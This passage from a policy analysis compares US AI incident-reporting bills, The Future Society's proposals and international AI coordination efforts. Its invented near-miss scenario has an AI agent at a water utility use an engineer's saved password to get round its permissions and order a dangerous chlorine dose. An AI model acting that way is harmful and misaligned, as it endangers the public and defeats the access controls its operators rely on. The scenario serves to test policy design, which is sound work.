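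The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, has shorter deadlines. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Members of the public could also report incidents. From 2028, Congress and the president would receive an annual summary without company names.

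Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would also create incident databases, according to PolicyRisk (2026). Its 21-day deadline applies to giving the National Security Agency access to a model before release, not to reporting incidents. Warner and Senator Thom Tillis proposed a similar bill in 2024. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Sens. Warner, Tillis offer bill to bolster tracking of AI-powered cybersecurity incidents* that the bill's database would be voluntary and include near misses.

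| Bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risks | Referred to House Energy and Commerce Committee, 25 June 2026 |
| S. 5061 | None confirmed | Introduced 21 July 2026; referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement for imminent danger to life | House text dated 22 July 2026; later progress unconfirmed |

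The committee referrals come from LegiScan (2026) and PolicySoup (2026). All three bills will lapse with this Congress unless they become law first.

A fourth bill most closely resembles the voluntary half of TFS's design. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures, and would support common definitions and a national database. Congress has therefore seen versions of both halves of the design, but in separate bills.

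### Burden and lawsuits

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had also warned of "onerous compliance burdens", as Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape* reported.

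TFS's compulsory list is short, so this objection is weaker against its proposal than it would be against a duty to report every malfunction. Thierer and TFS disagree mostly about how to draw up the list. Thierer would base it on what a model can do, which a developer can test, while TFS would base it on what has happened, which a developer may not find out. Thierer's concern is reasonable for deaths, because a vague rule could leave companies investigating thousands of doubtful cases. But filing a report looks like a small burden when a company knows its system caused a power cut.

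Thierer also objected that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make the proposal hard to pass. Jeanmarie replied that a properly designed system would reduce that risk. Companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably, and one that had reported incidents, learned from others and made improvements would have written evidence of its care.

Jeanmarie's reply is a good answer for a company that reports a fault and fixes it. If the company reports the fault but keeps selling the product unchanged, the report shows that it knew about the danger. When the report is due, the company may not yet know whether it can fix the problem, and its lawyers could reasonably advise against volunteering a near miss. The reply therefore depends heavily on the words "properly designed".

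Moran's bill would provide much of the missing protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through freedom of information requests. Victims could still sue using other evidence. Read literally, the ban would also stop a developer from showing its own report to a court to prove it had taken care, which is the benefit Jeanmarie described. The developer could still point to the repairs it had made. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section restricts who can see reports but lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them. It has no comparable ban on using reports in court, so Thierer's worry about litigation applies much more strongly to that bill.

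### An invented near miss

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to adjust the chemicals in a town's water supply. One night the agent decides that the chlorine level is too low. It doesn't have permission to make a large change, so it finds an engineer's saved password and uses it to order a dangerous dose. The pump happens to be switched off for maintenance, so nobody is hurt. An engineer discovers the order the next morning.

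Under TFS's design this is a near miss, and reporting it is voluntary. Reporting would have been compulsory if the pump had been running and someone had died. If the water company files a report, other utilities using the same model could check their own systems, and the developer might learn that it has happened elsewhere, but the company can say nothing if it fears bad publicity.

The Action Plan doesn't require anyone to report the event. If the water company asked for help, the responders might have better training and equipment for dealing with AI. The company could also share what it knew through the AI-ISAC, although an agent that misbehaves without any attacker may not fit the centre's focus on security threats. The revised federal playbooks wouldn't apply, since the water company isn't a federal agency.

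Under Moran's bill, if the Commerce Department had designated the model, the developer would have to report within seven days of learning what the agent did. Using the password counts as obtaining unauthorised access, so the developer would have to report it even without the rule on near misses. If other utilities were still running the same agent, the risk could count as ongoing, and the developer would have to report sooner. But the bill doesn't require the water company to tell the developer, so the seven-day period might never start.

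If the agent had been allowed to change the dose but had misread a sensor, the danger to the town would have been the same. But the agent would not have evaded any control, and the bill's near-miss rule covers only the kinds of danger on its list. The developer would probably have nothing to report unless the Commerce Department had added such failures by regulation.

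## Coordination with other countries

The third theme of TFS's March 2025 submission was coordination with other governments. Utilities in other countries could be using the same AI agent as the water company, and a US incident database would not by itself warn them. It is unconfirmed which international bodies the submission wanted the United States to work through, what governments should agree on, and whether those governments included China.

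### What TFS had already proposed

TFS had written about these questions a few months earlier, while Joe Biden was still president. Its report *Weaving a Safety Net*, which it summarised in *Safer together* on the OECD's AI website, was about the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

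TFS wanted the institutes to run joint tests, exchange staff and agree in advance how to share data in an emergency. It also suggested that they recognise one another's results. If Britain's institute had tested a model, for example, Japan's could accept the findings instead of repeating the tests, which would save the institutes and the developer money. The institutes would have to trust one another's methods first, so joint tests would probably need to come before mutual recognition.

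The institutes could also specialise, with one focusing on incident response and another on technical tests. TFS warned that relying on partners for critical work would be risky, because a political shift could lead one of them to stop cooperating. The Trump administration has since remade the American institute, which makes the warning look prescient.

In *Safer together*, TFS considers three kinds of secretariat to run the network but doesn't choose between them. Members could take turns, as the G7 countries do, which would spread influence but make long projects harder to sustain. A permanent office in one country would be more stable, though other members might suspect it of favouring its host. The UN or the OECD could give the network more legitimacy and help it reach countries without institutes, but their procedures could slow its response to new dangers.

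TFS advised the network to work with the UN only selectively, to protect the network's independence and technical focus. It also recommended contact with non-Western organisations, including the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which would have given China a channel to the network without membership.

### Joint testing, denial and common limits

"International coordination" can mean at least three different policies. Allies can test models together, as the network's members do. They can deny technology to rivals, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have done by restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China. Rivals can also agree on common limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

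A government can restrict a rival's access to technology while also seeking limits that both countries accept, but these policies sometimes conflict. Restrictions are meant to keep the rival behind, while shared limits need its consent and usually a way to verify compliance. Years of export controls could make China less willing to negotiate, but the United States could also offer to ease them in return for an agreement.

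*Safer together* is mainly about joint testing. It does not propose denying technology to rivals or call for a treaty. From September 2025, TFS campaigned publicly for common limits. The March submission therefore most likely asked for joint testing, possibly as a step towards common limits, but this is an inference from what TFS published before and after it.

Joint testing could develop into common limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review from the same month, recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of those models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network does research and has no power over companies, so this would be a major change.

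### What other respondents wanted

Mark Kennedy, a former Republican congressman, came closest to TFS's earlier position. In *Input for AI Action Plan*, Kennedy (2025) wanted the United States to lead through the International Network. He presented AI as a contest over whether it would advance democracy or fuel authoritarianism, which made working with allies part of competing with China. World Privacy Forum's *WPF provides comments on U.S. AI Action Plan* also urged the government to take part in the network, but as a way to build trustworthy AI.

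In its submission, IAPS (2025) leaned towards a strategy of denial, asking the government to build trust in American AI, keep a strategic advantage over foreign adversaries and prepare for AI-enabled attacks from them. Trust matters to this strategy because a country that distrusts American systems may buy Chinese ones.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wanted to deter rivals from AI projects that could destabilise the world. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, the group said the United States had "a narrow window to shape global norms". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the related Center for AI Safety, had explained the idea of deterrence earlier that month in a strategy written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that a country close to building superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage the project,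 first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. Fear of sabotage might then discourage every country from trying to build superintelligence.

This kind of deterrence requires each side to know what the other would treat as intolerable, but it doesn't require a treaty. It can therefore produce something like a common limit between countries that don't trust each other. The danger is that one side mistakes an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project and attacks it.

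Groups concerned about extreme risks did not all support the same policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which proposed a moratorium on uncontrollable AI, also asked the White House to end the "free giveaway" of frontier technology to adversaries. It wanted AI companies to get privileged access to the power grid only if they could show they were protected against foreign theft. *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, from MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, recommended coordinating with China on AI governance while restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI also wanted the United States to keep its technological lead. These requests are compatible if the lead is useful for bargaining, but less so if the United States intends to keep racing regardless of what China offers.

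### The third pillar of the Action Plan

The administration mostly chose to deny technology to rival countries, while also planning a large programme of exports to friendly ones. The table summarises the seven chapters of the plan's third pillar, based on AGORA's copy of the plan.

| Subject of chapter | Main instruction | Type of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| AI exports | Collect offers from industry for complete AI packages | Trade with allies |
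| International bodies | Oppose Chinese influence and promote innovation | Resistance to restrictive common rules |
| Chip controls | Explore ways to verify where advanced chips are | Denial |
| Chip-making equipment | Control components as well as major systems | Denial |
| Allies' controls | Get allies to adopt matching restrictions | Denial |
| Frontier model tests | Have CAISI lead national security evaluations | None required |
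| Biosecurity | Improve screening of synthetic DNA orders | Mainly domestic |

A complete package, or "full stack", includes chips, models, software, applications and standards. The administration reasons that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals. An executive order signed on the day of the plan's release set up the programme. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that a group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. Companies had to submit proposals within 90 days of a public call and comply with US export law.

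This was a change from Biden's approach. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Trump rescinded it and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. In CNAS notes on the plan (2025), Janet Egan described a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it overseas, and said the government would need sustained diplomacy to rebuild the country's reputation as a reliable partner.

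The plan is much more restrictive towards China. It calls for allies to adopt US export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies cannot. The allies' cooperation matters because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. If persuasion fails, the plan suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States control some goods made abroad with American technology. It also recommends agreements among small groups of countries rather than relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

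The plan contains far less on joint testing. It does not mention the International Network, and its instructions for CAISI to examine foreign models don't depend on allies' help. It also directs agencies to gather intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects", a recommendation IAPS highlighted under monitoring foreign capabilities. This intelligence is useful for denial and deterrence. It would also help check whether a rival was keeping an agreement, though the administration did not propose one.

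### The argument over international rules

In the plan's chapter on Chinese influence, the administration objects to many international AI rules. It says that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation, that their vague codes of conduct conflict with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It instructs diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The administration is therefore willing to take part in these bodies, but mainly to stop them from restricting American companies.

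At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The best argument for common limits is that they address the administration's own fear of losing to China. If only American companies had to stop short of a dangerous capability, Chinese companies could overtake them. A limit that applied to both countries would remove much of that disadvantage. The Global Call for AI Red Lines argues that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and cites as a precedent the US-China agreement not to hand control of nuclear weapons to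 AI.

That precedent is encouraging but fairly weak. Neither government was likely to want software deciding when to launch its missiles, so they gave up little by making the promise. A ban on AI that improves itself would require both to give up a technology they may believe could be decisive. Each would want strong evidence that the other was complying, but AI training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

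Verification may therefore matter more than whether the United States and China share values. Some of the plan's tools could help. For instance, the government wants location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers, and the same technology might help inspectors find large computing facilities covered by a treaty. Inspectors would need other methods to learn what the chips were computing.

Governments could also start with a less ambitious step, such as discussing best practices for responding to AI incidents. In November 2025 CNAS recommended doing this with international partners, "including adversaries". China and the United States could agree whom to call after a dangerous malfunction without agreeing to limit what their companies build. A hotline might stop one government from mistaking the malfunction for an attack.

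### The International Network under Trump

The US institute was the network's first chair, but SIIA, a software industry association, was already describing the institute's future as unclear when the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. When the institute became CAISI, its new remit included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its international work thus came to include resisting the kind of rules that some supporters hoped the network would eventually lead to.

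Other members continued the joint tests. Australia's Department of Industry described a third exercise, which aimed to find better ways of testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Four Australian organisations, including the national science agency's data unit, contributed to the technical work. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. TFS had proposed a similar division of labour, with different institutes leading on different dangers.

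In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States, which had founded the network, remained a member but no longer led it. The new name drops the word "safety", as CAISI's had. It fits the joint tests reasonably well, but it makes the network sound even less like the treaty overseer described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

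American leadership would have been useful to both the United States and other countries. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so CAISI could help foreign institutes get access to models and, in return, draw on the work of its better-funded British counterpart. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made cooperation harder. They affected allies as well as adversaries, so a government considering American AI for its hospitals or power stations now has to take into account that Washington might cut off access.

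### Red lines and the Paris Call

TFS pursued a much more ambitious form of coordination by co-organising the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Campaigners launched it during the General Assembly on 22 September 2025, two days before Kratsios spoke at the UN. The two lead organisers were Niki Iliadis, TFS's director of global AI governance, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

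The red lines would prohibit certain uses of AI or certain behavior by AI systems. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples such as giving AI authority over nuclear launches, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the campaign doesn't endorse a specific list, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation. Supporters of a ban on mass surveillance, for example, may find it much harder to agree on which existing systems it would cover.

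More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories also include the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Their support shows that influential people in both countries find the idea acceptable, though it doesn't commit either government.

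By 2026, The Future Society (TFS) was describing its international work in a way that depended less on the US government. It lists three areas: building coalitions around red lines, creating cross-border systems for reporting and responding to incidents, and helping governments, "primarily middle powers", to adopt rules for powerful AI. Middle powers can agree on reporting forms and safety standards among themselves, but they can't impose a limit on frontier AI that the United States and China reject. They could still make access to their markets depend on complying with it.

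Some other countries were already interested in incident reporting. In February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, stressed coordinated transparency and incident reporting at a session in New Delhi with speakers from Singapore, Malaysia and the World Bank, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

By early December 2026, weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines. Six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the more modest Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it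 is closer to what TFS wanted from the International Network in 2024 than to the red lines.

Ten companies signed the arrangement and so promised to share warnings, including three of the most important American AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US government did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.
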